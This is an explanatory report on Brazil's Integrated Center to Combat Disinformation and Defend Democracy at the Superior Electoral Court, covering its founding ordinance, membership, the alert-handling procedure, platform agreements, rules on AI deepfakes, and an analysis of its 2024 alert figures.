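# Brazil's Integrated Center to Combat Disinformation and Defend Democracy (CIEDDE)

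## Why the center was created, who belongs to it and what it may do

The Integrated Center to Combat Disinformation and Defend Democracy (CIEDDE, its Portuguese initials) is a coordinating body at Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE). Alexandre de Moraes, then the court's president, created it on 12 March 2024, about seven months before that year's municipal elections. It links the electoral courts with prosecutors, police, government lawyers, the telecommunications regulator and the bar association, and gives them a common channel to the large online platforms. It deals with false or manipulated content about elections, including deepfakes, which are audio, images or video digitally made or altered to show a person saying or doing something they did not.

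### The court and its earlier work on disinformation

The TSE is both an election authority and a court. Its staff organize the vote, and its justices write the detailed rules for campaigning and decide disputes over them. Many countries split these jobs between separate bodies. Below the TSE are 27 Regional Electoral Courts (TREs), one for each state and one for the Federal District. In its *Relatório de Gestão 2022-2024* (2024), an account of Moraes's presidency, the TSE expected more than 153 million eligible voters and about 630,000 candidates in 5,569 municipalities in 2024. It could not follow that many local campaigns from Brasília alone, which is probably why the center was designed to rely so heavily on the TREs.

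The court had been working on disinformation for years by then. The TSE's *Plano Estratégico Eleições 2024* (2024) traces the effort to December 2017, when the court set up an advisory council on the internet and elections. During the 2018 campaign, false stories began to target the court and the electronic voting system. The TSE responded by creating a strategic cabinet of its justices, prosecutors, the executive branch and the bar, which looks a lot like an early version of the center. In August 2019 it started a broader program, but only for the 2020 elections. More than 60 organizations took part, and WhatsApp banned 1,042 accounts after it and the court opened a channel for reporting mass messaging.

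After 2020 the court concluded that working only during election seasons would not be enough, because campaigns against the voting process continued between elections. On 4 August 2021 it made the program permanent, as the Permanent Program to Combat Disinformation (PPED). The PPED has full-time staff in the Special Advisory Office on Combating Disinformation (AEED). *Ataques à democracia e à votação eletrônica são retomados pela extrema direita*, a partisan article from Democracia Socialista, dates the office's creation to 2022.

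The PPED protects the electoral process, meaning the courts, the voting system and the conduct of the vote. In its 2024 plan, the TSE excluded false content about candidates and parties unless it could damage the integrity, credibility and legitimacy of the process itself. A faked recording of a mayoral candidate insulting voters would ordinarily fall outside the program.

### The February 2024 rules on AI

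Campaign fakes of that sort come under Resolution 23.610, the TSE's 2019 rules on election propaganda. On 27 February 2024, two weeks before the center opened, the court amended them through Resolution 23.732 to regulate AI for the first time. The TSE's management report lists the main changes. Campaigns must disclose their use of AI and may not use bots to simulate a conversation with a candidate or anyone else. The court also banned deepfakes and made platforms liable if they fail to take down certain material immediately, including disinformation, hate speech, Nazi or fascist ideology and antidemocratic statements. It planned a repository of its past decisions to speed up later rulings on false content.

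Labeling a deepfake does not exempt it from the ban, which covers synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person to help or harm a candidacy. Correio Braziliense's *TSE contra a desinformação* (2026) explains that the ban applies even if the person consented. The newspaper gives an example from July 2026, when the Liberal Party's convention played an AI-generated video of former president Jair Bolsonaro endorsing his son for president. The simulated Bolsonaro began by saying that he was a simulation. Electoral lawyer Luís Antônio da Silva Filho still saw signs of a possible violation, if it were shown that the video simulated a statement Bolsonaro had never actually made.

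Breaking the rules can bring a fine of 5,000 to 30,000 reais, according to an interviewee in Correio Braziliense (2026), published on 9 July. In serious cases, a court can treat the conduct as abuse of power, cancel a candidacy or a mandate, and bar the person responsible from office for eight years. For the 2026 general elections, the Electoral Court also voted unanimously to ban the posting of modified content in the 72 hours before the vote and the 24 hours after it, Richter (2026) reported in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*. According to the July interview, the ban covers even properly labelled AI content if it uses a candidate's image or voice.

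### Ordinance 180, article by article

The TSE (2024) set up the center through Ordinance 180, which has five articles. The court's president issues such ordinances alone, whereas the justices vote on resolutions. A later president could presumably amend or revoke the ordinance alone too.

Under Article 1, the center's purpose is to help the electoral courts work with the branches of government, other state bodies, and public and private institutions. Within the electoral sphere, this joint work covers education in citizenship, democratic values and digital rights, and efforts to combat disinformation and hateful, discriminatory and antidemocratic speech.

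Article 2 covers membership. The TSE president chairs the center, and seven people from inside the court sit under the chair:

- the secretary-general of the presidency
- the director-general of the court's secretariat
- the director of the Electoral Judicial School, the court's training arm
- two auxiliary judges of the presidency
- the secretary of communication and multimedia
- the head of the AEED

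The same article provides for inviting four outside bodies: the Prosecutor General's Office, the Ministry of Justice and Public Security, the Federal Council of the Brazilian Bar Association, and Anatel, the telecommunications regulator. The president may also invite other institutions to contribute and attend meetings, and the text expressly mentions social networks and private messaging services. These platforms therefore take part only if the president invites them and they accept.

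Article 3 gives the center four duties:

1. During the election period, promote cooperation between the electoral courts, public bodies and private entities, above all the platforms, so that Resolution 23.610 takes effect. This includes helping the TREs with the proper use of AI in elections, with disinformation and deepfakes, and with protecting voters' freedom of choice.
2. Coordinate courses, seminars and studies on citizenship, democracy, digital rights and electoral disinformation.
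3. Organize advertising campaigns against disinformation and hateful or antidemocratic speech, and in defense of democracy and the electoral courts.
4. Suggest changes in the rules to the bodies that can make them.

Article 4 leaves implementation to the TSE's existing units, each in its own area, and Article 5 brings the ordinance into force on publication.

The first duty is broader than the PPED's scope because it ties the center to the propaganda rules, which protect candidates as well as the voting system. On paper, a deepfake of a candidate for mayor falls within the center's duties even where the program doesn't cover it. But the center works within the program and relies on its staff, so the ordinance leaves some doubt about how much of this additional work anyone was supposed to do day to day.

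The center's four duties let it promote, coordinate, organize and suggest, but not order the removal of content. The ordinance also gives it no power to fine anyone or open an inquiry. Judges order removals under the electoral rules, and platforms can take content down under their own terms of use. The center's limits are harder to see because its chair also holds the TSE presidency. According to the TSE's *Elections 2024*, an English-language description of the center, the presidency can order a removal when a platform declines to act and the court has already ruled on similar facts. The center helps bring the case to that stage, but the presidency issues the order.

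### The launch

At the launch, Justice Minister Ricardo Lewandowski took a harder line than the ordinance suggests. He said the Brazilian state would not hesitate to use "police power" against fake news in the 2024 campaign, Rede Onda Digital (2024) reported. He then said that Moraes wanted the center to emphasize education, though "of course" it had a repressive component for abusive conduct, especially hate speech and fake news. He denied that it would be a censorship body.

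That is a secondhand account of Moraes's position. His own best-known statement on the subject came in June 2022, when he said the electoral courts would not tolerate "militias, personal or digital" that attacked democracy. The TSE's management report presents it as the guiding statement of his presidency of the court. Lewandowski's police power was real, but it belonged to the participating institutions, and the center did not acquire it by inviting them.

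### How the membership grew

Lewandowski signed his ministry's agreement with the court on the day of the launch. The TSE (2024) published the terms, under which the two sides agreed to exchange information, speed up communication with other bodies and the platforms, and help with courses and public campaigns. They could also issue statements defending the voting system when they thought it useful. The agreement involved no money. Staff stayed with their own employers, and officials kept their independence in individual cases, so prosecutors and police officers did not take orders from the center.

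According to the planned calendar in an annex, the members were to agree on a communication procedure by 30 April 2024, meet monthly from May to August and every two weeks in September, and then work without interruption, in shifts, around the two voting rounds in October. The calendar does not show whether the meetings took place.

The Attorney General's Office, which represents the federal government in court, joined the center on 3 April 2024. Ordinance 180 had not named it among the four invited bodies, so the TSE (2024) used the president's general power to invite other institutions. The terms were close to the Justice Ministry's, with added clauses on secrecy and personal data. The Federal Police also joined that month. They already answer to the Justice Ministry, so their separate membership was presumably meant to give investigators direct contact with the center.

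That made six outside public and professional bodies. The TSE's *Relatório de Ações e Resultados Eleições 2024* (2024) describes a real-time communication network linking the court to those six, all 27 TREs and the platforms. The court's accounts differ on which platforms belong to the network. The report lists Meta's services, TikTok, Kwai, Telegram, LinkedIn and X but not Google, while the TSE's English page mentions Google Brasil. That page also omits the Attorney General's Office and the Federal Police from its list of member institutions, although the procedure it describes involves the police immediately when a complaint suggests a crime. The platforms made their specific commitments in separate agreements with the TSE, and Ordinance 180 includes them only as possible guests.

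### The center and the AEED

Outsiders easily confuse the center with the AEED, and the court's own publications do little to distinguish them. According to the TSE's results report, which the AEED produced, the AEED is responsible for coordinating and carrying out the program "together with" the center.

The AEED is a permanent office inside the court. Each day its staff triaged alerts, the reports that institutions and members of the public submitted through the court's online system. They checked whether each alert fell within the program's scope and added context such as fact-checks or official clarifications before it went to the TREs and the platforms. The center is a group of senior officials from several institutions, and its main duty applies only during the election period. It supplied contacts and agreed procedures so that, for example, an alert suggesting a crime could be referred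 to the right institution. The head of the AEED is also a member of the center. AEED staff therefore probably did most of the routine work credited to the center in 2024.

### Three presidents, and the center's status in 2026

Moraes's term ended in June 2024, before the official campaign began. Cármen Lúcia succeeded him and chaired the center through the municipal elections. In an ordinance of 29 July, the TSE (2024) recorded her choice of Andrea Jane Silva de Medeiros and Júlio Ferreira de Andrade for the two seats reserved for auxiliary judges.

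Kassio Nunes Marques took over as the court's president on 12 May 2026, before that October's general elections. He is the first Bolsonaro appointee to lead the court, as noted in The Rio Times' *Nunes Marques Leads Brazil Electoral Court Before 2026 Vote*. Before he took over, an analysis in Correio Braziliense (2026) suggested that the change could be seen as a gradual return to the electoral courts' traditional role of guaranteeing electoral rules. A president who preferred that model would have no obvious reason to abolish the center, but might give it little prominence.

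There is little evidence of what happened to the center. The best evidence that it still operates is the July 2026 interview in Correio Braziliense, in which the interviewee described it in the present tense as a body linking the court's technical staff with prosecutors, the Federal Police, the Attorney General's Office, the bar and the main platforms. But the interviewee is an outsider, and could have given the same description even if the center had hardly met since 2024.

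However, the center is missing from a series of official acts and statements. In June 2026, the TSE (2026) created a permanent commission on AI in the electoral courts, with a focus on disinformation, and put an AEED official in charge. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.764* (2026), adopted the same month, changed the court's structure without affecting the AEED or the center. In July, the TSE (2026) required large platforms to file plans for complying with the election rules and assigned the court's president to review them. On 1 September, in *Lançamento TSE Facilita*, a speech introducing guidance on the platforms' procedures, Nunes Marques (2026) thanked the AEED, the Attorney General's Office and Anatel but did not name the center, which was supposed to bring them together.

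The newest body is the Advisory Council on Information Integrity and the 2026 Elections, which the TSE (2026) created by Ordinance 495 of 4 August. It has seats for people from ten fields, including AI, organized crime, the press, public health, diplomacy and constitutional or electoral law. Members serve without pay, meet about once a month and advise the president through studies, opinions and recommendations. The council's term ends on 31 December 2026 unless the president extends it.

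This council does not replace the center. Nunes Marques created the council by rewriting the 2017 ordinance on the old internet council, and he did not change Ordinance 180. The new council reserves no seats for the police, prosecutors or platforms, and its duties do not include handling alerts.

The cooperation agreement with the Justice Ministry ran for two years from 12 March 2024, and the one with the Attorney General's Office ran for two years from 3 April 2024. Both could be extended, but it is unclear whether they were. Without an extension, they lapsed before the 2026 campaign. No known ordinance revokes, amends or replaces Ordinance 180, so the center most likely still exists formally, but the available evidence does not establish whether it operated during the 2026 elections.

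## How a report moves through the center

Moraes approved the center's working procedures on 27 May 2024 through Ordinance 386, which also brought them into force (TSE, 2024). The TSE's *Manual de Procedimentos* (2024) describes how a report of false content moves from an online form to a possible removal order.

### Filing an alert

The form is part of the court's online Electoral Disinformation Alert System (SIADE). Anyone can use it, and the manual mentions citizens, the center's member bodies, the TREs, political parties and the institutions that work with the PPED.

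The court redesigned its existing alert system for 2024. The old version had four categories: false claims about candidates or parties, false claims about the electoral courts or the voting machines, hate speech and political violence, and unsolicited campaign messages on WhatsApp. The new one covers every form of disinformation listed in Resolution 23.610, according to the TSE's results report, and has eight categories, according to the TSE's English-language page. Each category comes with an explanation and a link to the court's past rulings on it. The person filing an alert picks a category, gives the web address of the content and can attach files. SIADE then assigns the alert a number.

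In August 2024 the court added a free phone line, 1491. The center was also to analyze reports made by phone, according to *TSE Lança Canal para Denunciar Desinformação nas Eleições!*, an article on the local news site Em Ribeirão. The manual is older than the phone line and has no step for calls, so someone presumably had to type them into SIADE. If a caller had heard a suspicious clip but had no link to it, the platform would have had little information for finding it. According to Correio Braziliense (2026), the court also accepts complaints about irregular campaign propaganda in the 2026 elections through a separate app, Pardal Móvel.

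### Automatic matching and human triage

After someone files an alert, the SIADE software first checks for earlier alerts about the identical web address. If the center is already processing that address, the content has already come down, or staff have closed an earlier alert as out of scope, SIADE attaches the new alert to the old one so nobody has to repeat the work.

The only use of AI stated in the manual is matching identical web addresses, which hardly needs AI and fails as soon as someone uploads the same clip at a new address. The TSE's English page describes an automated system that classifies complaints by topic, although under the manual the person filing chooses the category. Neither document describes a tool for telling whether a recording is fake.

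Every other alert goes to a staff member, who first decides whether it is within scope. If it is, the staff member searches the court's past rulings for the same or similar content. Both steps rely on articles that the TSE added to Resolution 23.610 in 2024.

Article 9-E makes platforms liable if they fail to take down certain material immediately during the election period. Besides disinformation and hate speech, its 2024 list included threats against election officials and AI-generated content without the required label. Under the manual, staff use this list as a filter and close any alert that falls outside it. An unlabeled deepfake of a candidate could therefore pass this filter, even though the PPED's plan left out most false content about candidates. But in its results report, the TSE said the filter was the program's scope and did not mention article 9-E. It is unclear which filter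 staff applied to candidate deepfakes.

Under Article 9-F, when false claims about the voting system, the electoral process or the electoral courts reappear, judges must follow the TSE justices' collective decisions about identical content. This also applies to content with "substantial similarity", so that people can't avoid a ruling by re-editing a video or changing a few words. Staff at the center likewise search for earlier decisions about identical or substantially similar content.

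They search the TSE's public repository of decisions, which the court keeps under article 9-G and has sorted by subject. One heading covers AI content that breaks the labeling rules or spreads disinformation. In March 2026, the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) amended article 8 to require judges to consult the repository when they police false claims about the electoral process.

The repository is most useful against old falsehoods. A story about rigged voting machines can come back at every election, and the court has probably ruled on some version of it. A deepfake of a mayoral candidate is more likely to be new, with no earlier ruling to apply.

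### From triage to a removal order

Once an alert passes triage, the center sends it to several recipients at the same time:

- The TSE's communications secretariat records an existing fact-check or starts a new one.
- The platform concerned gets an email and, if it belongs to the center, can open the alert in SIADE. Other platforms cannot see it.
- The TRE gets the alert if the problem is confined to particular municipalities.

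If staff see signs of a crime during triage, the center also informs federal prosecutors and the Federal Police immediately.

The platform has two hours to assess the alert and can record in SIADE what it did and why. After two hours the alert returns to the center, where staff close it if the platform has taken action or if they find nothing relevant under electoral law. The AEED also checked whether platforms had carried out the measures they reported, according to the TSE's results report.

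If the platform has done nothing, or not enough, and the alert is relevant and within scope, the center sends a report to the office of the TSE's president. The office can order content removed if the court has already ruled on the same facts. The manual also lets it order accounts blocked on the same condition. The center forwards the order to the platform and, under a 2023 agreement between the court and the regulator, to Anatel, whose role is presumably to have telecoms companies block access to a site or service if necessary. SIADE marks the alert with a red flag until the recipient complies.

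The presidency can also use the center to pass the alert to other institutions. The Attorney General's Office can sue over civil wrongs, prosecutors can act on crimes and electoral offenses, the Justice Ministry and the Federal Police can deal with suspected crimes, and the bar association can take legal steps to defend the constitutional order. If no earlier ruling covers the content, these referrals are the presidency's only option under the manual.

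### The test a platform applies

The court's documents conflict over what a platform should check during those two hours. Under the TSE's manual, the platform assesses whether the content breaks electoral law, using the rulings in the repository as a guide. But in the results report, the TSE described platforms checking alerts against their own terms of use. The two tests can lead to different decisions, because a platform's rules might allow a deepfake as satire when an electoral judge would ban it, or forbid a post that is legal.

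The platforms signed memoranda of understanding, which are cooperation agreements with the court for a single election. They did not write the manual or the results report, so the memoranda are probably the best guide to what they thought they had agreed to do. The memoranda differ too.

In 2024, Meta's Brazilian subsidiary agreed with the TSE (2024) to process alerts in line with both the law and its services' policies. Another clause releases Meta from any action that does not fit those policies, so in practice the outcome probably depended on them. Under TikTok's agreement with the TSE (2024), the court's staff would use the repository to look for possible illegality, and TikTok would then act under its own policies. Telegram's agreement was closer to the manual. Under the TSE's *Memorando de Entendimento nº 7/24* (2024), Telegram itself would analyze alerts about possible breaches of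 Resolution 23.610.

Seven platforms signed memoranda for the 2026 elections, including Meta and TikTok, Correio Braziliense reported. The agreements with the other five still contain different tests:

- Telegram kept the electoral-law test in its new agreement with the TSE (2026).
- Kwai, a short-video app, agreed with the TSE (2026) on the same test and included that year's amendments.
- LinkedIn's agreement with the TSE (2026) resembles TikTok's from 2024, with the court screening alerts against the repository and LinkedIn then applying its own policies.
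- Google agreed with the TSE (2026) to analyze alerts on the basis of its policies.
- X's agreement with the TSE (2026) makes X's own rules the exclusive basis for action. It adds that a measure by X does not automatically confirm that a user broke electoral law.

So the court had still not secured a common test two years after publishing the manual. A specialist interviewed by Correio Braziliense said the remaining limits on enforcement included the platforms' own criteria, differences in jurisdiction and slow compliance with court decisions.

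Meta, TikTok and Telegram promised in 2024 to cooperate with the center, but none of these five agreements for 2026 mentions it. Telegram's 2024 agreement describes the reporting channel as the center's, while its new one describes it as SIADE's. Google, LinkedIn and Kwai also agreed to use SIADE, but X only gave the court an email address. The alert system therefore continued into 2026, but the agreements add to the doubt about whether the center did.

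### Whether the two-hour deadline binds anyone

The two-hour deadline does not appear to bind the platforms. Moraes set it in a manual he approved alone, and the manual has no penalty for missing it. A platform that responds late risks only having the center review the alert again and perhaps report it to the presidency.

The platforms also negotiated looser terms. On 2 August 2024, about two months after the manual came out, Meta agreed with the TSE to a 24-hour deadline. The same day, TikTok promised its best efforts to finish within 24 hours and said it would flag any case that needed longer. X accepted a 24-hour deadline in 2026. The 2026 agreements with Google, LinkedIn, Telegram and Kwai set no deadline. Meta's 2024 agreement and the 2026 agreements with X and Telegram state that the company will face no sanctions if it fails to keep its commitments.

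The deadline makes more sense as an instruction to the center's own staff to return to an alert after two hours.

Platforms still have separate legal duties. Article 9-E requires immediate removal in the cases it lists, and judges set deadlines in their orders. The memoranda keep court orders out of the alert channel. A platform could therefore reply to an alert within two hours and still be liable for leaving the content up. It could also ignore an alert about lawful content without breaking any law.

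### An invented example

Suppose that, two weeks before the 2024 vote, an Instagram account posts an audio clip in which a small-town mayoral candidate seems to promise to close the local hospital. The clip is a deepfake and carries no AI label.

A voter files an alert at 10:00 with a link to the post. SIADE finds no earlier alert about that link, so a staff member reviews the new one. The clip falls within article 9-E if it is unlabeled AI content, but the manual does not explain how staff should establish that. They might have to rely on the candidate's denial or a fact-check. The staff member decides to proceed, finds nothing similar in the repository, and at 11:00 sends the alert to the communications secretariat, Meta and the TRE.

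The alert returns to the center at 13:00 under the manual, but Meta has until 11:00 the next day under its memorandum. If Meta removes the clip, staff close the alert. Otherwise, the center can report the matter to the presidency, but the presidency has no earlier ruling to apply. The candidate's best hope is then a local electoral judge, who can order removal in a case the candidate brings or under the electoral courts' power to police campaign propaganda. The TRE's copy of the alert may help because it gives the local authorities a chance to act before anyone sues.

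If the account's owner were also offering to sell rival campaigns a video version, the case might be criminal, because Brazil's Electoral Code punishes people who produce, offer or sell videos with false content about candidates. Staff would inform federal prosecutors and the Federal Police at triage, without waiting for Meta. The police might open an inquiry, but that would not take the clip down, so the rest of the procedure would continue.

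If the TSE had already ordered the removal of the same clip, staff would find the ruling in the repository. Meta would still have its chance to respond. If Meta did nothing, the TSE's presidency could order the clip's removal, and the center would send that order to Meta and Anatel.

A ruling by the town's own judge would probably not be enough, because the repository contains TSE decisions. The TSE's March 2026 amendments reduce this problem. A platform that knows about a removal order from any electoral court must now take down identical or substantially equivalent posts without waiting for a new order, or it shares liability. The judge can also notify other platforms so they can stop the content from spreading there.

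The center can do much less about a clip that spreads on WhatsApp. Under its 2024 agreement with the TSE, Meta accepts alerts about content in WhatsApp Channels, which are feeds that users can follow. Elsewhere on WhatsApp, it accepts only the phone numbers of accounts that voters suspect of mass messaging. A clip in a family group has no web address to report. The propaganda rules in Resolution 23.610 also don't apply to messages that individuals send consensually, in private or in restricted groups. WhatsApp could block a number that had sent the clip to thousands of people, but that would not delete the copies already on their phones.

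### Removal without a new case

A single voter's alert can lead to a removal order from the presidency. No candidate, party or prosecutor has to bring a new case, and the manual includes no step for the person who posted the content to respond.

Augusto Aras, then Brazil's Prosecutor General, objected to this kind of power in October 2022, before the center existed. In ADI 7261, he asked the Supreme Court to strike down Resolution 23.714, the TSE's removal rules for that year's election. The rules allowed the TSE's president to extend a decision of the full court to identical content posted elsewhere. Aras argued that the resolution permitted censorship, created prohibitions and penalties without a law from Congress, and took away prosecutors' role in starting such proceedings.

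The Supreme Court refused to suspend the rules that month and upheld them in December 2023. Justice Edson Fachin, who led the case, reasoned that the TSE had acted within its authority to regulate and police campaign propaganda. In his view, the rules were not prior censorship because the TSE intervened only after publication. He also stressed that campaigns are short and that false stories can distort voters' choices before an ordinary case ends.

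This reply is fairly strong when somebody reposts the same video, because the full court has already judged the content and a new case about every copy would achieve little except delay. It is weaker as a defense of the center's manual, which the Supreme Court was not reviewing in that case. The TSE's justices adopted the 2022 resolution together, whereas Moraes approved the manual alone. The manual also allows an order when an earlier decision concerns "the same facts", which might include a new recording that makes an old claim. Somebody then has to decide whether the two are equivalent, and the person who posted the recording has good reason to want a say.

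The TSE presidency's power to block accounts has been less certain since the court amended the rules in March 2026. Fake or automated profiles can now be removed from a platform if they are repeatedly used to commit electoral crimes or spread claims that the electoral courts have found false. But an official order to remove one requires a court case in which the accused can mount a full defense. A president's ordinance presumably cannot override a resolution adopted by all the justices, so an alert and an old ruling should no longer be enough to remove such a profile.

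## What the published figures show

The center received 5,250 alerts between 4 June and 27 October 2024, according to CIEDDE's *Dados consolidados*, a short set of tables on that year's municipal elections. That is an average of just under one alert for each of the 5,569 municipalities that voted. AEED staff triaged the alerts, and the TSE published the outcomes in its results report.

| Stage or outcome | Number | Share of alerts received |
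|---|---|---|
| Alerts received | 5,250 | 100% |
| Archived after triage | 1,972 | 38% |
| Sent to TREs as local matters | 1,287 | 25% |
| Analyzed by the AEED as national matters | 255 | 5% |
| Sent to platforms | 2,127 | 41% |
| Follow-up actions by partner bodies | 147, on at least 70 alerts | at least 1% |

Monthly alerts rose from 76 in June to 186 in July, 1,040 in August, when official campaigning began, and 2,014 in September. Another 1,934 came in between 1 October and the runoff on 27 October, or about 72 a day. This was slightly above September's daily rate, although only 51 municipalities held a runoff after the first round on 6 October.

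The total may or may not include reports made by phone. The TSE's *Eleições 2024* (2024), a general evaluation of the elections, counts 706 calls about disinformation to the 1491 line in the first round alone. It describes callers filing reports and getting guidance on sending them through SIADE, so it is unclear whether each call became an alert. If every call did, these calls would make up 13% of the total.

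The number of alerts is also a poor guide to how much false content was circulating. Damasceno, Barel and Costa, in *Integridade do sufrágio em ecossistemas digitais*, cite a 2024 survey of 21,808 people by the Senate's polling institute. In it, 71% said they had come across disinformation on social media, and very few of them can have filed an alert.

### Why the outcomes exceed the total

The four outcomes after triage add up to 5,641, which is 391 more than the number of alerts received, so some alerts must appear under two headings. This can happen because, under the center's manual, staff send a local alert to the platform and the TRE at the same time. The court doesn't explain the overlap, but the WhatsApp figures suggest where it occurs.

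Staff forwarded all 1,737 WhatsApp alerts to the platform. Together with the 1,972 archived alerts, the 1,287 regional ones and the 255 national ones, these add up to 5,251, one more than the total. Because the sum is so close to the total, the WhatsApp alerts were probably a separate stream, and the other 390 platform referrals were probably also counted as regional or national matters. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the one extra alert remains unexplained.

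If the inference is right, all the archived alerts came from the 3,513 that didn't concern WhatsApp, and triage was stricter than the table suggests, since staff would have archived 56% of those alerts rather than 38%. The TSE gives two reasons for archiving, missing information and content outside the PPED's scope, but no separate count for either. The archived total could include both an alert with no link and an alert about a faked video of a mayor.

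It would also mean that staff did not follow the manual closely. Outside WhatsApp, 1,542 alerts passed triage as regional or national matters, and under the manual each should have gone to the platform concerned. The center received only 948 alerts about independent websites or services missing from SIADE's list, so at least 594 of the 1,542 were about listed platforms, but staff forwarded only 390. In at least 204 cases, they seem to have sent the alert to a TRE, or analyzed it as a national matter, without telling the platform.

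### Which platforms received the alerts

WhatsApp accounted for 33% of the alerts received, Instagram for 27% and Facebook for 15%. Another 18% concerned independent sites or unlisted services. X accounted for 182 alerts, YouTube for 85, TikTok for 57 and Telegram for 25, while Kwai, LinkedIn and Threads accounted for 19 combined.

The share that staff passed on varied enormously:

- WhatsApp: 1,737 of 1,737, or 100%
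- X: 152 of 182, or 84%
- Telegram: 15 of 25, or 60%
- TikTok: 21 of 57, or 37%
- YouTube: 23 of 85, or 27%
- Facebook: 81 of 771, or 11%
- Instagram: 93 of 1,426, or 7%

Staff forwarded all 1,737 of the public's alerts about WhatsApp, probably because most reported suspected mass messaging. If staff had been judging content, they would surely have found some alerts incomplete or irrelevant. Outside its public channels, WhatsApp accepted only the phone numbers of suspect accounts, so staff had no post to compare with earlier rulings and little reason to hold an alert back. The TSE says it sent alerts to platforms for content analysis and "possible" mass messaging, but it does not say how many fell into each group.

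The TSE takes the concentration on WhatsApp as evidence of the app's importance in spreading false information, but that seems too strong. A campaign can send thousands of unsolicited messages that are true, and a phone number forwarded without a check on content shows only that somebody complained. WhatsApp makes up 82% of all platform referrals, so the headline figure of 2,127 mostly measures such complaints.

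Facebook and Instagram, by contrast, together drew 2,197 alerts, 42% of the total, but staff forwarded only 174. Many of the rest were probably about local candidates, and so were outside the PPED's scope or a matter for a TRE. Others may have lacked a working link. Repeat reports of the same post are a less convincing explanation, because the outcomes account for every alert, so any repeats must have been given the same outcome as the original or archived.

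X's figures are harder to interpret because a court order suspended the platform in Brazil from 30 August to 8 October, a period that included the first round of voting and all of September, the busiest month for alerts. The suspension probably explains why X had so few alerts, and the TSE acknowledges that it limited the company's cooperation, but it doesn't explain why staff forwarded such a high share of those alerts. Posts on X may have more often been about the voting system or the courts, which are the PPED's main concern. Staff may also have screened them less because the court had agreed to notify X by email as well as through SIADE. The center didn't publish monthly figures for each platform, so it is unclear how many of the 152 referrals reached X during the suspension.

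### What the partner bodies did

Federal prosecutors took 70 of the 147 follow-up actions, Anatel took 44, and the Federal Police took 33. The Attorney General's Office, the Justice Ministry and the bar association took none.

The TSE says the 147 actions concerned "at least" 70 alerts. This minimum equals the number of actions by prosecutors, so it may not come from a count of alerts. If each body acted no more than once on any alert, the prosecutors' 70 actions would cover 70 alerts, and the police and Anatel could have acted on the same alerts or on others. The total would then be between 70 and 147, or 1% to 3% of all alerts.

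Most of the actions were first steps, either opening an internal procedure, such as a police inquiry, or entering a case in an agency's own system. The TSE does not report how many inquiries led to charges or how many ended with investigators finding nothing.

Some of Anatel's 44 actions might be blocked websites, because under the manual the telecoms regulator becomes involved when the TSE's presidency issues an order. Blocked websites would be the closest thing to a result in the data, but the actions might equally be file entries.

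Three of the center's six outside members, the Justice Ministry, the Attorney General's Office and the bar association, took no recorded action on any alert in the campaign for which the center was created. Their roles may partly explain this. The Federal Police answer to the Justice Ministry, so the ministry could reasonably leave cases to them. The other two would mainly have been useful for lawsuits, which an alert about a local campaign would seldom justify.

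### Where the local alerts came from

São Paulo's TRE received 432 alerts, 33.6% of those sent to regional courts. Minas Gerais came next with 156 and Paraná third with 139. Tocantins received none.

São Paulo also has by far the most voters of any state. Based on *Número de municípios, zonas eleitorais, seções e eleitorado*, a table from Brazil's statistics agency, IBGE, it had 22% of the electorate, excluding the Federal District, which holds no municipal elections. The Southeast as a whole had 43% of voters and 53% of the alerts, and the South had 15% and 23%. The Northeast had 28% of voters but only 15% of the alerts. The North and the Center-West were also underrepresented in the alerts, by smaller margins.

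Damasceno and colleagues put the combined share of the South and Southeast at 78%, though the center's table gives 76%. They suggest that people in regions with less internet access report less, which could explain part of the gap between regions, but some states don't fit the regional pattern. Rio de Janeiro, in the Southeast, had about 5 alerts per million voters, well below the national rate of 8. Rio Grande do Norte, in the Northeast, had 12, almost as many as São Paulo. Paraná had the highest rate, at 16.

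Local politics probably mattered too, since a prominent race is likely to produce more complaints than a quiet one, regardless of the quality of internet connections. São Paulo's city election drew national attention, and mayoral candidate Pablo Marçal posted a forged medical report linking his rival Guilherme Boulos to drug use. According to Damasceno and colleagues, the post had 299,289 likes on Instagram before the electoral courts ordered its removal.

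The regional table also leaves out every alert that staff archived or treated as national. It shows where staff found a local matter to pass on, which may differ from where people filed alerts. Its title describes the 1,287 alerts as "handled" by the TREs, but the table does not show what the TREs did with them.

### Comparison with 2022 and 2020

The court's previous alert system received 43,559 reports between 21 June 2022 and 23 March 2023, according to the TSE's *Programa Permanente de Enfrentamento à Desinformação no âmbito da Justiça Eleitoral* (2023). Some came after the vote, during the unrest that led to the attack on government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023. The system had received 35,454 reports by the runoff on 30 October 2022, almost seven times the 2024 figure for a campaign of similar length.

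The number fell even though the court had widened the form for 2024 to cover every kind of disinformation in its propaganda rules. That change alone should have increased the number.

The smaller total in 2024 is weak evidence that there was less disinformation or that the public had lost interest in reporting it. The 2022 election was a presidential one in which the voting system was a campaign issue, and one false story about it could bring in reports from all over the country. The court had also recruited 2,102 volunteers from its staff nationwide and told them to use the alert system.

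The municipal elections of 2020 might be a better comparison, but the court's figures for that year are inconsistent. The TSE report puts the 2022 total at 566% higher than in 2020 in one place and 733% higher in another. These percentages imply roughly 6,500 or 5,200 reports in 2020, the same order of magnitude as in 2024. But the 2020 channel accepted only complaints about mass messaging, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

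Forwarding rates are also hard to compare. In 2022 the court sent 26,285 reports to platforms, which it gave as 68% of the total, but the correct figure is 60%. The 2024 rate was 41%, or 11% excluding WhatsApp. The rate may have fallen because staff became more selective, or because the wider form attracted more complaints that the program didn't cover.

### The missing results

The court published some results for 2022. Meta received more than 530 reports about Facebook and Instagram through the alert system during the official campaign and acted on 85% of the content. Its actions included warnings, labels and referrals to fact-checkers as well as removals. TikTok removed almost 83% of the posts reported to it. A count of the accounts that WhatsApp banned is available even for 2020.

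The center's tables and the TSE's results report contain no equivalent figures for 2024. They do not show how many posts were removed or accounts banned, how long platforms took to respond, how many times a platform refused to act, or how many removal orders the TSE's presidency issued after an alert.

The published figures don't break the alerts down by subject either, so they don't show how many concerned AI or deepfakes. The court had published such a breakdown for 2022, and the center had promised in its manual to report by category and by action taken. Anyone who wants to know how common deepfakes were in the campaign has to rely on counts made outside the center.

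The center sent 390 alerts to platforms other than WhatsApp, so this channel led to removals in at most 390 cases, plus any involving WhatsApp's public channels. TREs and judges may have secured other removals, but those would be due as much to the courts as to the center.

The AEED's monitoring is similarly hard to assess. From July to October 2024, the AEED sent the TSE's presidency 110 daily reports on disinformation, highlighting cases that might need more than an administrative response. The TSE says the reports revealed trends and guided strategy, but its results report gives no example of a trend they revealed or a decision they changed.

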